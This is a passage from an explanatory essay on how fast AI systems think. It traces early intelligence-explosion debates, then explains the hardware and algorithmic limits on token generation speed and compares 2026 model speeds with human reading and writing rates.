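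Past experience gave some support to Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms. Sotala cited a report by advisers to the US president on a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Yudkowsky's example was chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, could compete with IBM's computer Deep Blue while considering about two moves a second, because his brain did so much pattern recognition in parallel. Later, the program Deep Rybka 3.0 played far better than Kasparov on much more ordinary hardware than Deep Blue's.

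Yudkowsky had heard friends object that the first advanced AI might think slowly even while using a large share of the world's computing power, so nobody could speed it up just by buying more machines. He found this hard to assess, because he expected AI to depend more on algorithms than on hardware, but he would not call it implausible. He guessed that such an AI would not be so slow that its programmers got too bored to work with it.

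He also saw a danger in deliberately building a slow AI on huge amounts of hardware to give developers time to react. An AI that needs that much hardware to think slowly probably has inefficient algorithms, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a better algorithm might suddenly make it very fast. He said he was generally uncertain on this point.

### Telescopes, laboratories and fast thinkers

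A fast mind may still have to wait for events in the physical world, and Yudkowsky noted that some fields depend on instruments more than others. He wrote that if astronomers thought twice as fast, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Physicists who need a new particle accelerator would have the same trouble. Theoretical mathematicians were at the other extreme, because in 2013 little except their own thinking speed limited them.

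He used working hours to judge whether equipment or thinking limits a field's progress. Observatories and accelerators schedule every minute of their equipment's time, but most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the main limit, laboratories would keep it running, so he concluded that researchers' brains are the limit in most fields. The test is clever, but it overlooks the time that experiments themselves take. A biologist can go home while a cell culture grows, and the experiment takes just as long however quickly the biologist thinks.

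Sensors and robotic tools were improving more slowly than computers, so on existing trends fast researchers would soon be waiting for their robots. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had yet had much reason to build faster tools, since human brains were slow too, and that people would invest in them once they became the bottleneck. But he acknowledged that building better tools takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm, and that this delay might keep an AI's progress slow enough to prevent a sudden explosion.

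He answered that an AI able to work out by thought alone how proteins fold could order custom proteins from laboratories and use them to build molecular machines, which would then build faster tools. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins accurately, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This shows that solving the folding problem is not enough to produce such machines, though it doesn't refute him, because he had in mind a far more capable AI using the predictions.

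He also objected to picturing a fast AI as a lone spirit trapped in a statue. He preferred to imagine a whole civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection, learning all it could from the data it already had and looking for quicker ways to act. Its wait might be very long in subjective time but not seem long to people outside.

### Fifty thousand players against one

Yudkowsky also considered what happens when more minds work on a problem. His main example was a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov played over the internet against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them, and a fifth master advised. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

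The team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, so having more players clearly helped. But it still lost to Kasparov, even though Yudkowsky estimated that its voters had about ten thousand times as many synapses as he did. Yudkowsky blamed poor communication. A player who had analysed a position well could only describe the analysis in words, while AIs might copy the skill, or even the state of mind, directly from one to another.

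Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World team's forum during the game. He accepted that Kasparov's one-sided access to his opponents' thinking weakened the evidence "substantially". The game was also a poor test of numbers against individual skill, because most of the voters were much weaker players than Kasparov.

The number of scientists had grown vastly, but Yudkowsky judged that the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If problems were getting harder, or discoveries had to come in sequence, he reasoned, running more AIs would help no more than hiring more scientists had. He thought it more likely that human institutions were wasting talent, a problem that a single AI spreading onto more hardware might not have. He admitted that he was judging most fields from a great distance and that the sociology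 of science was not his subject.

Despite these doubts, Yudkowsky still expected "some sort of incredibly fast thinking" to arrive eventually, because processors already performed sequential steps so much faster than brains. He thought that an AI designed by people would probably need far more steps per thought than necessary at first. Better algorithms or more hardware could remove many of those steps, and thinking might speed up gradually or all at once. He found it hard to guess at what stage that would happen.

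### What each side predicted

The people who expected fast minds made several predictions that later events could test:

- Hardware will be plentiful by the time somebody finds the right program, so the first human-level AI will think quickly (Vinge, 1993).
- The time between chip generations will shrink once machines do the research (Yudkowsky, 1996).
- Engineers will build brain-like chips that think hundreds of times faster than people, and eventually a million times faster.
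- Extremely fast thought will arrive at some stage, even if faster chips are not the main cause (Yudkowsky, 2013).

The doubts can be tested too:

- Computing power will jump when massively parallel machines become common, while memory lags behind (Leitl, 1996).
- Adding researchers will not make hardware improve proportionately faster (Hanson, 1998).
- A brain-sized mind on ordinary GPUs will think at about human speed.
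- Extra hardware will let AI systems consider more at once, or run more copies, without thinking much faster (Sotala, 2012).
- Fields that depend on slow instruments will speed up much less than mathematics does (Yudkowsky, 2013).

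## Why did AI become parallel, and why does it still write one token at a time?

Leitl expected the next jump in computing power to come from massively parallel machines, and it did. The chips that run AI today have lower clock speeds than a desktop processor from 2004, but they do hundreds of thousands of multiplications per clock cycle. A language model can use all of that power when it learns from a text or reads a question, but it has to write its answer one token at a time.

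### Heat and the end of faster clocks

Until about 2003, processors kept getting faster at sequential work. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) compares Intel's 386 chip of 1986 with the Pentium 4 of 2003. Over those 17 years, the clock rate and the number of transistors both rose 200-fold, doubling about every 27 months. Forecasters who treated Moore's law as a law about speed were close to right during this period.

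Both gains came from smaller transistors. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when a transistor's dimensions, voltage and current all shrink by the same factor, κ. According to *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020), a paper on climate modelling, the transistor switches κ times faster, uses 1/κ² of the power and takes up 1/κ² of the area. A chip full of the smaller transistors therefore gives off no more heat than before. If κ is 1.4, the new chip has twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and uses the same amount of electricity.

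This worked only while the voltage kept falling. The power a circuit uses grows with its clock rate and with the square of its voltage, as Markov (2014) explains in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*. But a transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch on, and very small transistors leak current even when they are off. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) attributes the breakdown of Dennard's rule around 2006 to these two effects, which the rule had left out. If the next generation of transistors is again 1.4 times smaller and 1.4 times faster but needs the same voltage, each transistor uses as much power as its predecessor. Twice as many fit in the same space, so the chip gives off twice as much heat.

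Clock speeds hit a limit abruptly. Intel's chips reached 2 GHz in August 2001, and according to *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004), the earlier trend would have taken them to 10 GHz by early 2005. Instead, Intel was selling 3.4 GHz chips. It postponed a 4 GHz model in mid-2004 and cancelled it that autumn because the heat would have required awkward cooling equipment. The chip industry's official roadmap had also forecast 10 GHz for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

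Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used them to put several processors, called cores, side by side. Slower cores save a lot of power. If halving a core's clock rate allows its voltage to drop by a fifth, two such cores can do the work of the original with 64% of the power, provided the work can be divided between them. Sutter warned programmers that two 3 GHz cores don't add up to a 6 GHz processor, and that a program written as a single sequence of instructions would use only one of them.

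AI chips take this much further. The ordinary 2004 processor that Sutter described ran at about 3.4 GHz and had one arithmetic unit for whole numbers and one for numbers with fractions. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022, runs at about 1.76 GHz. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 blog post by the AI researcher Ege Erdil, divided the H100's rated output by its clock rate and got about 564,000 units, each able to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total on every tick. That count is for 8-bit numbers, which need much simpler circuits than those in the 2004 processor's arithmetic units. Even so, in 18 years the clock rate roughly halved while the number of multipliers rose from one or two to more than half a million. The B200, a later NVIDIA chip with 208 billion transistors, does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second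 as the H100.

### Why neural networks suited these chips

Most programs of 2004 could not have kept half a million multipliers busy, but neural networks can, because nearly all their work is matrix multiplication. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the products. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs needs 100 million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. Adding the products in pairs takes another 14 steps. The layer therefore involves a huge amount of work but few serial steps, though the layers themselves have to run in order.

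GPUs suit neural networks well because drawing a 3D image is a similar job, with the same calculation applied to many points. NVIDIA later added circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices. Speed also depends on software. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the example of AMD's MI300X, which is rated for about a third more arithmetic per second than NVIDIA's H100. In independent tests, it reached less than half its rated speed and was slower than the H100, which Patel and Singh attribute to AMD's less mature software.

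Language was harder to fit onto parallel chips than images, because words come in order. For years the usual tool was the recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and, after each token, updates a set of numbers that serve as its memory of everything so far. It can't process the hundredth token until it has finished the ninety-ninth, so a text of 10,000 tokens takes at least 10,000 steps in a row, leaving most of a GPU idle.

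In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which has no running memory of this kind. Instead, an operation called attention lets each position in the text draw directly on whichever earlier positions are relevant. The network processes all positions at the same time, one layer after another. A transformer with 100 layers goes through the same 100 layers in sequence whether the text has ten tokens or 10,000. This takes extra work, because 10,000 tokens make up to 100 million pairs of positions to compare, but GPUs are good at that sort of work.

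Training can take full advantage of this design because the text already exists. Given the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", the model has to predict "cat" from "The", "sat" from "The cat", and so on. It can make all these predictions in a single pass, with each one based only on the words before it. Developers could therefore train on far more text in the same time, and transformers replaced recurrent networks in nearly all large language models.

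The switch to transformers limited serial depth. A recurrent network does more steps in sequence as its input gets longer, while a transformer's single pass always has the same depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* argues that recurrent networks can solve problems that can only be solved step by step, but that a single pass through a transformer cannot solve them in general. The argument depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption in complexity theory, and it concerns the hardest cases of each problem, so a transformer may still handle most cases that come up in practice.

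### How a model writes an answer

When the model writes, the text it needs doesn't exist yet. Generation goes like this:

1. The model runs the whole prompt through its layers in one parallel pass. For every token, each layer also stores some numbers that later tokens will need to consult. This store is called the key-value cache.
2. The pass ends with a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the program picks one of them.
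3. The chosen token goes back in as input. The model runs it through all the layers, consulting the cache for everything earlier, and gets probabilities for the next token.
4. The program repeats the third step until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

Engineers call the first step prefill and the rest decode. Ma and Patterson, two Google engineers, describe prefill as naturally parallel and decode as "inherently sequential" in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). Writing *n* tokens takes *n* passes in a row, and *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) points out that this holds however much parallel hardware is available. Twenty chips can write twenty answers at once, but they can't each write a twentieth of the same answer, because the second part depends on how the first part ends. (Diffusion language models,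 which revise a whole passage at once, are an exception.)

Writing one token at a time creates a long chain of dependent steps. If a model has 100 layers and each needs four matrix multiplications in sequence, a 1,000-token answer takes 400,000 matrix multiplications, one after another. The hardware spreads each multiplication over many multipliers, but it can't start one until the previous one has finished.

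### The memory floor

Leitl's other point in 1996 was that memory was failing to keep up with processors. For language models this turned out to matter more than the clock rate. A chip's multipliers can only work on numbers that are already on the chip, and a large model doesn't fit there. The H100 has about 50 megabytes of fast cache, while a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The weights therefore stay in separate memory beside the processor, and for every token the chip has to read them all in again. This sets a minimum time per token:

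time per token = bytes of weights read / total memory bandwidth

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates this for a small model with seven billion weights, or 14 gigabytes, on NVIDIA's A100 chip of 2020. The A100 reads about two terabytes a second, so reading the weights for each token takes at least 7 milliseconds, and one user can get at most about 145 tokens a second. The chip's multipliers could handle more than 20,000 tokens a second if the data reached them in time, so serving a single user at 145 tokens a second leaves them idle over 99% of the time.

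Patel and Singh apply the same formula to a model with 70 billion weights. The ceilings are for one user, and assume that the system does nothing except read weights:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Tokens per second, 16-bit weights | Tokens per second, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 24 | 96 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 34 | 137 |
| B200 | 8.0 | 57 | 229 |

Adding arithmetic units doesn't change any of these numbers. The H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but faster memory, so its ceiling is over 40% higher.

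A provider can raise the maximum speed by dividing the weights among several chips that read their shares at the same time. Eight B200s have a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second. If each token requires reading 100 gigabytes of weights, the eight chips take about 1.6 milliseconds per token, which allows at most 640 tokens a second. Long texts lower this maximum because the system also has to read the key-value cache for every token. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache reaches 43 gigabytes when the text is 128,000 tokens long.

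Memory bandwidth also limited the imagined copy of a brain on 2010 GPUs to about human speed. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has since widened. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of high-precision arithmetic on NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

### Erdil's estimate of 50 tokens a second

In his 2024 post, Erdil estimated the speed of language models from how long a GPU takes to do each matrix multiplication. He was arguing against people who inferred from clock rates that AI must think many orders of magnitude faster than humans. A GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but useful work takes many ticks. On an A100, fetching a number from the nearest cache takes around 30 ticks, and from the next cache 200 to 350. Because of these delays and the time needed to start each operation, even the smallest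 matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds.

A multiplication big enough to make good use of the chip took about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumed a model with about 100 layers and two multiplications in sequence per layer, which gives

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

or 50 tokens a second. An A100 ticks about 28 million times in those 20 milliseconds. It can also read about 40 gigabytes from memory in that time, so the estimate is close to the memory floor for a model that fills half of the chip's 80 gigabytes.

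Erdil said this was why nobody was serving language models at much higher speeds. It was a reasonable description of large models in early 2024, but several of its assumptions were about economics or about the hardware of the day:

- The figure of 100 microseconds assumes that the provider wants good use of the chip. A provider willing to leave most of the multipliers idle can run smaller multiplications. Two hundred of them at the minimum of 4.5 microseconds take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second.
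- Later chips read their weights faster. The B200 has four times the A100's bandwidth, and it can also work directly with 4-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the space of 16-bit ones.
- Faster links let more chips share each multiplication. NVIDIA now sells racks in which 72 GPUs exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second each, where earlier systems linked only eight at such speeds.
- The estimate allows one pass of the full model for each token, and providers have since found ways to get several tokens out of one pass.

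One assumption has survived. The layers still have to run in order, so the number of sequential steps per pass hasn't fallen much.

### Waiting for other chips

Eight chips are faster than one, but 8,000 are not faster still, because chips that share a multiplication each compute only part of the answer. They have to combine the parts, in an operation called an all-reduce, before the next multiplication can begin.

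A year after his blog post, Erdil published a much more detailed model of these delays, *Inference economics of language models* (2025), for the research group Epoch AI. He takes the figures from NVIDIA's own software. Starting a matrix multiplication takes about 4 microseconds, and an all-reduce takes at least 6.8 microseconds even when there is almost no data to exchange. A typical transformer needs four of each per layer, so 100 layers add 4.3 milliseconds of delay per token. With the same delays, the eight B200s in the earlier example would take 5.9 milliseconds per token instead of 1.6, and their speed would fall from 640 to about 170 tokens a second.

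Erdil also showed that there is a best number of chips, even for someone who doesn't care about cost. In a simplified version of his model, let *m* be the time one GPU would take to read all the weights, and let *a* be the delay for passing a message between two neighbouring chips, multiplied by the number of all-reduces per token. With *N* chips, the reading time falls to *m*/*N*. The number of chips taking part in each all-reduce grows with the square root of *N*, so

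time per token = 2a(√N − 1) + m/N

Adding chips shrinks the second term and increases the first. Setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives the best number of chips:

N = (m/a)^(2/3)

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and therefore 320 all-reduces per token. At one microsecond per message, *a* is 0.32 milliseconds, while *m* on an H100 is about 42 milliseconds. Adding chips therefore shortens the time per token only up to 26 chips, where it is about 4.3 milliseconds, or 234 tokens a second.

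For large models, the shortest possible time is roughly proportional to a^(2/3) × m^(1/3). Doubling the memory bandwidth halves *m*, which shortens the time by only about 20%, while halving the delay between chips halves *a*, which shortens it by 37%. Erdil concluded that for short texts, communication between chips limits speed more than memory bandwidth does. Ma and Patterson agree that delay matters more than bandwidth in the links between chips, because the messages are small and frequent.

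The formula also implies that bigger models are slower, though less than proportionately. Erdil's rule of thumb is that a model with four times as many weights writes half as fast. This matches measurements Google published in 2022 for three versions of its PaLM model. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token.

Engineers at NVIDIA were more optimistic. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Efficient LLM Inference* that 128 chips with memory already on sale could give one user more than 700 tokens a second from Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. Erdil's maximum for the same model was 122. Much of the difference comes from the delays, because Davies and colleagues assumed that an all-reduce takes 0.2 to 1.5 microseconds, as specialised hardware had achieved, and ignored software delays. Their results show what better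 engineering could achieve, while Erdil's were closer to what providers could do in 2025. Davies and colleagues thought new kinds of memory could bring speeds above 2,000 tokens a second, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms.

### One fast user or many slow ones

A chip that reads all of a model's weights to produce a single token leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused. Providers avoid this by batching, or running many users' requests through the model together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch.

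The number of requests a provider can batch before the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights depends on the chip. Each weight takes two operations per request, a multiplication and an addition. Suppose each weight takes up *p* bytes, and the chip can do *C* operations and read *B* bytes from memory per second. The arithmetic and the reading then take equally long when the batch contains *pC*/(2*B*) requests, which is about 300 for an H100 with 16-bit weights. In the simplest case, a provider can serve 300 requests almost as quickly as one, at a three-hundredth of the cost per request.

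In practice, users slow each other down. Each request has its own key-value cache, so the amount of data to read grows with the batch. The messages between chips also grow. Davies and colleagues calculated that Llama 3 405B on 128 chips would give a single user 776 tokens a second. With as many users as the memory could hold, the system would produce 337,000 tokens a second in total, more than 400 times as many, but each user would get only 28.

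*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) measures the cost of this trade-off using benchmarks for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Running the model DeepSeek R1 on B200s cost about $0.56 per million output tokens when each user got 50 tokens a second, and about $4 when each user got 125. Each token cost about seven times as much at 2.5 times the speed.

Smaller batches probably explain a faster, more expensive version of Claude that Anthropic introduced in early 2026. The company didn't disclose how it worked. Patel and colleagues inferred that it used smaller batches, as did Goedecke in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, because the increases in speed and price were about what smaller batches would produce. One of Goedecke's readers suggested that Anthropic might instead be using more speculative decoding, a way of guessing several tokens ahead, and Goedecke accepted that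 this was possible.

Batching makes the speed a user sees partly a business decision. A service that writes 50 tokens a second may be running on chips that could write several times faster in smaller batches, for a customer willing to pay for the multipliers this would leave idle.

### Reading fewer bytes

One way to lower the memory floor is to use only part of the model for each token, so that the system has fewer bytes to read. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, but it picks 8 out of 256 experts in each of these layers and uses only 37 billion weights per token. For a single user, this cuts the amount of data read by a factor of 18.

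Batching undoes much of this saving, because different tokens need different experts. If the choices were random, a batch of *b* tokens would use a fraction 1 − (31/32)^b of DeepSeek's experts, since each token uses one in 32. That is 3% for one token, 12% for four and 64% for 32. Patel and colleagues measured 50 to 60% at a batch of about 32, slightly less than the formula gives, perhaps because some experts are chosen more often than others.

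The provider also has to keep all the experts in memory, which takes more chips and therefore more communication. It isn't settled how much speed is left after that. Erdil calculates a top speed of 215 tokens a second for a similar DeepSeek model, compared with 122 for Llama 3 405B, which uses all its weights for every token. Davies and colleagues find that DeepSeek is the slower of the two, in calculations that include an extra delay for moments when too many tokens need the same expert.

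Another way is to store each weight less precisely. Developers commonly trained models with 16 bits per weight, but a model often works nearly as well with its weights rounded to 8 or even 4 bits. Patel and Singh call this the most consequential step a provider can take, because going from 16 to 4 bits quadruples every ceiling in the table above. Erdil found that each halving of precision cuts the time per token by only about 20%. Patel and Singh's ceilings include only reading time, whereas Erdil's model spreads the weights over many chips, so much of the total time comes from delays between chips, which rounding doesn't shorten.

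Rounding can make a model less accurate. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly lower with 4-bit than with 8-bit numbers. They used school-level maths problems that are very easy for current models, so the scores would probably not have shown a moderate loss of ability.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

With speculative decoding, a large model can produce several tokens per pass. The method works because a transformer can check text much faster than it can write it. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then processes the whole draft in a single pass, as it does in training or when reading a prompt, and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The system keeps the draft up to the first token that fails the check, replaces that token and starts again from there.

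The check is designed to give the output exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written everything. Suppose the small model gives a token probability *q* and the large model gives it probability *p*. If *p* is at least *q*, the system always accepts the token when the small model proposes it. Otherwise it accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*, so tokens that the small model proposes too often appear with probability *p*. Tokens that it proposes too rarely fall short by *p* − *q*. When the system rejects a token, it draws the replacement from the tokens that fall short, in proportion to their shortfalls, which makes up the difference exactly.

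If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α, a draft of γ tokens produces on average

(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

tokens per pass. Erdil found that α was usually between 0.7 and 0.9 for models in the Llama family. With α at 0.8 and drafts of five tokens, each pass gives about 3.4 tokens. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, drafting and checking together take 1.5 times as long as an ordinary pass, so the text appears about 2.2 times faster. In Erdil's full model, speculative decoding raised the speed of Llama 3 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second at a similar cost per token.

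Developers train some newer models to propose several future tokens themselves, so these models don't need a separate assistant. Patel and colleagues found that this multi-token prediction cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 at 150 tokens a second from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. The benefit is smaller in large batches, where the multipliers have less idle time for checking guesses. Mixture-of-experts models also gain less, because the drafted tokens may need different experts, which the chip has to read from memory.

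Drafting is still partly sequential, because the small model writes its draft one token at a time. A longer draft is also more likely to contain an error, and everything after the first error is useless. The method works best on predictable text.

### Keeping the model on the chip

The most direct way to lower the memory floor is to keep the weights next to the multipliers. A chip's fast memory, SRAM, is made of the same kind of transistors as the processor and can supply data far more quickly than separate memory chips. But it takes up much more room per byte, so a chip of ordinary size holds very little.

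The American company Groq accepted this limit and used many chips. Each has about 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 terabytes a second, ten times that of a B200. Patel and Singh report that running a 70-billion-weight Llama model takes about 576 chips, in nine racks, and gives each user around 300 tokens a second. They estimate that this is about ten times as fast as an H100. Erdil found that Groq was only two to three times faster than the fastest services that spread a model over several NVIDIA chips.

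Groq's chips have high total bandwidth, but they work largely like an assembly line, with each group of chips holding a few layers and passing its results to the next. They can process many tokens from different users at once, but each token still has to go through every stage. If only one chip were working on a token at any moment, reading 140 gigabytes at 80 terabytes a second would take 1.75 milliseconds, which allows about 570 tokens a second no matter how many chips there are.

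Cerebras, another American company, makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. The chip has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, with a total bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second. It could read its entire memory in about two microseconds, so the memory floor is almost zero for a model that fits on the wafer. The sequence of layers then becomes the main limit on speed. Davies and colleagues assumed that the parts of such a wafer could combine their results in as little as 0.8 microseconds and would do so three times per layer. For a model with 100 layers, these steps alone would take 240 microseconds per token, which would keep the speed below about 4,200 tokens a second.

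The largest models don't fit on one wafer. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon became too large for SRAM, and Groq and Cerebras had to add external memory to their designs. A provider can also split a model over several wafers. Goedecke first assumed that Codex-Spark, a fast coding model that OpenAI runs on Cerebras hardware, fit on one wafer, but he changed his mind after readers pointed out that Cerebras was already running a model with about 355 billion weights.

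SRAM is also an expensive way to produce tokens in bulk. Davies and colleagues found that systems with separate memory chips produced more tokens for the same money and electricity, as long as the delays between chips were short. Companies have nevertheless been willing to spend heavily on speed. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 for a reported $20 billion, and a month later OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras, partly for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

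## How much faster than people are today's systems?

Most users of the strongest AI models get text at about 50 tokens a second, the rate Erdil estimated in early 2024. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services, keeps a page of live measurements for each model. In late November 2026, its page *GPT-6 Astra* listed that OpenAI model, released in September, at 45 to 49 tokens a second. The firm measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, at about 62 (*Claude Fable 5.1*) and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 75 (*Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*). Less powerful models can be much faster. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at over 280.

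These speeds cover all the text a model generates, including its reasoning before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* counts this reasoning even when the provider hides it, and records a speed of zero when a request fails because of the provider.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Each costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That is a fifth less than their predecessors.

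Artificial Analysis also estimates how many minutes a model takes per task on its Intelligence Index, a set of tests in knowledge work, coding and science. The figures below come from its pages on GPT-6 Astra, *Anthropic* and *Google* as they stood in late November. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons.

| Model | Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
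| Claude Fable 5.2 | max | 65 | 41.8 | $26.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | 62 | 15.1 | $9.08 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | xhigh | 61 | 23.6 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 60 | 32.8 | $7.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | 57 | 19.2 | $6.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low | 54 | 5.5 | $3.10 |

The firm calculates these times by dividing the number of tokens a task takes by the speed at which they arrive. The results are therefore closer to the time a model spends writing than to the total time elapsed, and probably leave out much of the wait for other programs to run. Even by this measure, it is hard to give a model a single speed, since Fable 5.2 takes nearly eight times as long at maximum effort as at low effort.

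### The price of faster service

Providers can run models much faster for customers who pay more. In early 2026 Anthropic started selling a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6. It ran up to 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary service, or about 170 tokens a second, at six times the price. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark passed 1,000 tokens a second around the same time, but was less capable than OpenAI's best models.

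Cerebras then reached almost the same speed with a much larger model. AI Prompt Packs, a small website, reports that the company served Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second. It credits the measurement to Artificial Analysis. It also reports that Cerebras completed a coding request with 10,000 tokens of input in 5.6 seconds, compared with 163.7 seconds on the model developer's own service.

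In August, OpenAI offered a few customers a faster version of its best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also runs on Cerebras hardware and writes up to 750 tokens a second (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). OpenAI described this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Compared with the 75 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured, the gain is up to tenfold. OpenAI gave no price at the time.

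The next version could run on ordinary chips. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, announced that GPT-6 Astra could run up to eight times faster than standard on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the family that includes the B200. That top speed would be a little under 400 tokens a second.

Speed has also become cheaper. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 again offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed, but now costs twice the standard price instead of six times. OpenAI charges three times the standard price, or $120 per million output tokens, for GPT-6.2 Astra in Ultrafast mode, and will charge six times the standard price from March 2027.

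Customers don't always get the advertised speed. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol at a tier below Ultrafast. Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to AI providers, listed the equivalent tier for GPT-6 Astra at 84 tokens a second, about 1.8 times the standard speed, for twice the price.

*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Cerebras, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode finished Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many academic fields, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, and that Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes and did about as well. If each model answered the questions one at a time, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 16 seconds per question and Claude Fable 5 averaged 113. Cerebras ran the comparison, and the result favours the company. The two models worked inside different agent software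 and may have written very different amounts of text, so the sevenfold gap is not due to hardware alone.

### Words per minute

A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, so 50 tokens a second is 2,250 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies in *How Many Words Do We Read Per Minute?* and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. They read aloud at 183, which is a reasonable stand-in for fluent speech.

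Writing is much slower. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), 168,000 volunteers copied sentences on their own keyboards at an average of 52 words a minute. People who also have to think of the words are slower still. They wrote about 19 words a minute in a small IBM study, *Patterns of Entry and Correction in Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition Systems* (Karat, Halverson and colleagues, 1999).

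| Human activity | Words per minute | Ratio at 50 tokens a second | Ratio at 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composing at a keyboard | 19 | about 120 | about 1,800 |
| Copying at a keyboard | 52 | 43 | about 650 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 12 | about 180 |
| Reading silently | 238 | 9 | about 140 |

The speed ratio varies by a factor of more than twelve depending on which human activity is used for comparison. Composing is the closest match to what a model does when it writes a report, and it gives the largest ratios. But a person who composes 19 words a minute spends most of that time thinking, and a model does much of its thinking in tokens the reader never sees.

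Models take in text even faster than they write it, because they process a whole prompt in parallel. If the 10,000 tokens in the Kimi request had been ordinary prose, a person would have needed more than half an hour to read them. Kimi, running on Cerebras hardware, took 5.6 seconds to read the request, work out a response and write it.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted in *What Will GPT-2030 Look Like?* that the language model of 2030 would process words about five times as fast as a person thinks. His range was from half to twenty times human speed, which he took to be about 380 words a minute. He also expected that a customer could raise the model's speed to 125 times a person's by paying five times as much for each operation.

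By this measure, the central forecast came true at least four years early. At standard speed, the strongest models produce 45 to 75 tokens a second, which is five to nine times Steinhardt's rate for human thought. Ultrafast mode produces 750 tokens a second, which is 89 times that rate and about 70% of the 125-fold figure.

He was too optimistic about the price of extra speed. He expected 25 times the speed for five times the price, but OpenAI's Ultrafast mode made GPT-6 Astra at most eight times faster, at a regular price six times the standard one. The forecast could still turn out wrong in either direction, because the models of 2030 may be much larger, which would slow them down, but they will also run on newer chips.

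The weakest part of the forecast is its figure for the speed of human thought. People don't put most of their thinking into words, so nobody can time it the way Brysbaert timed reading. If silent reading is the baseline instead, the same models are 9 to 14 times faster than people.

### Fast writing and slow answers

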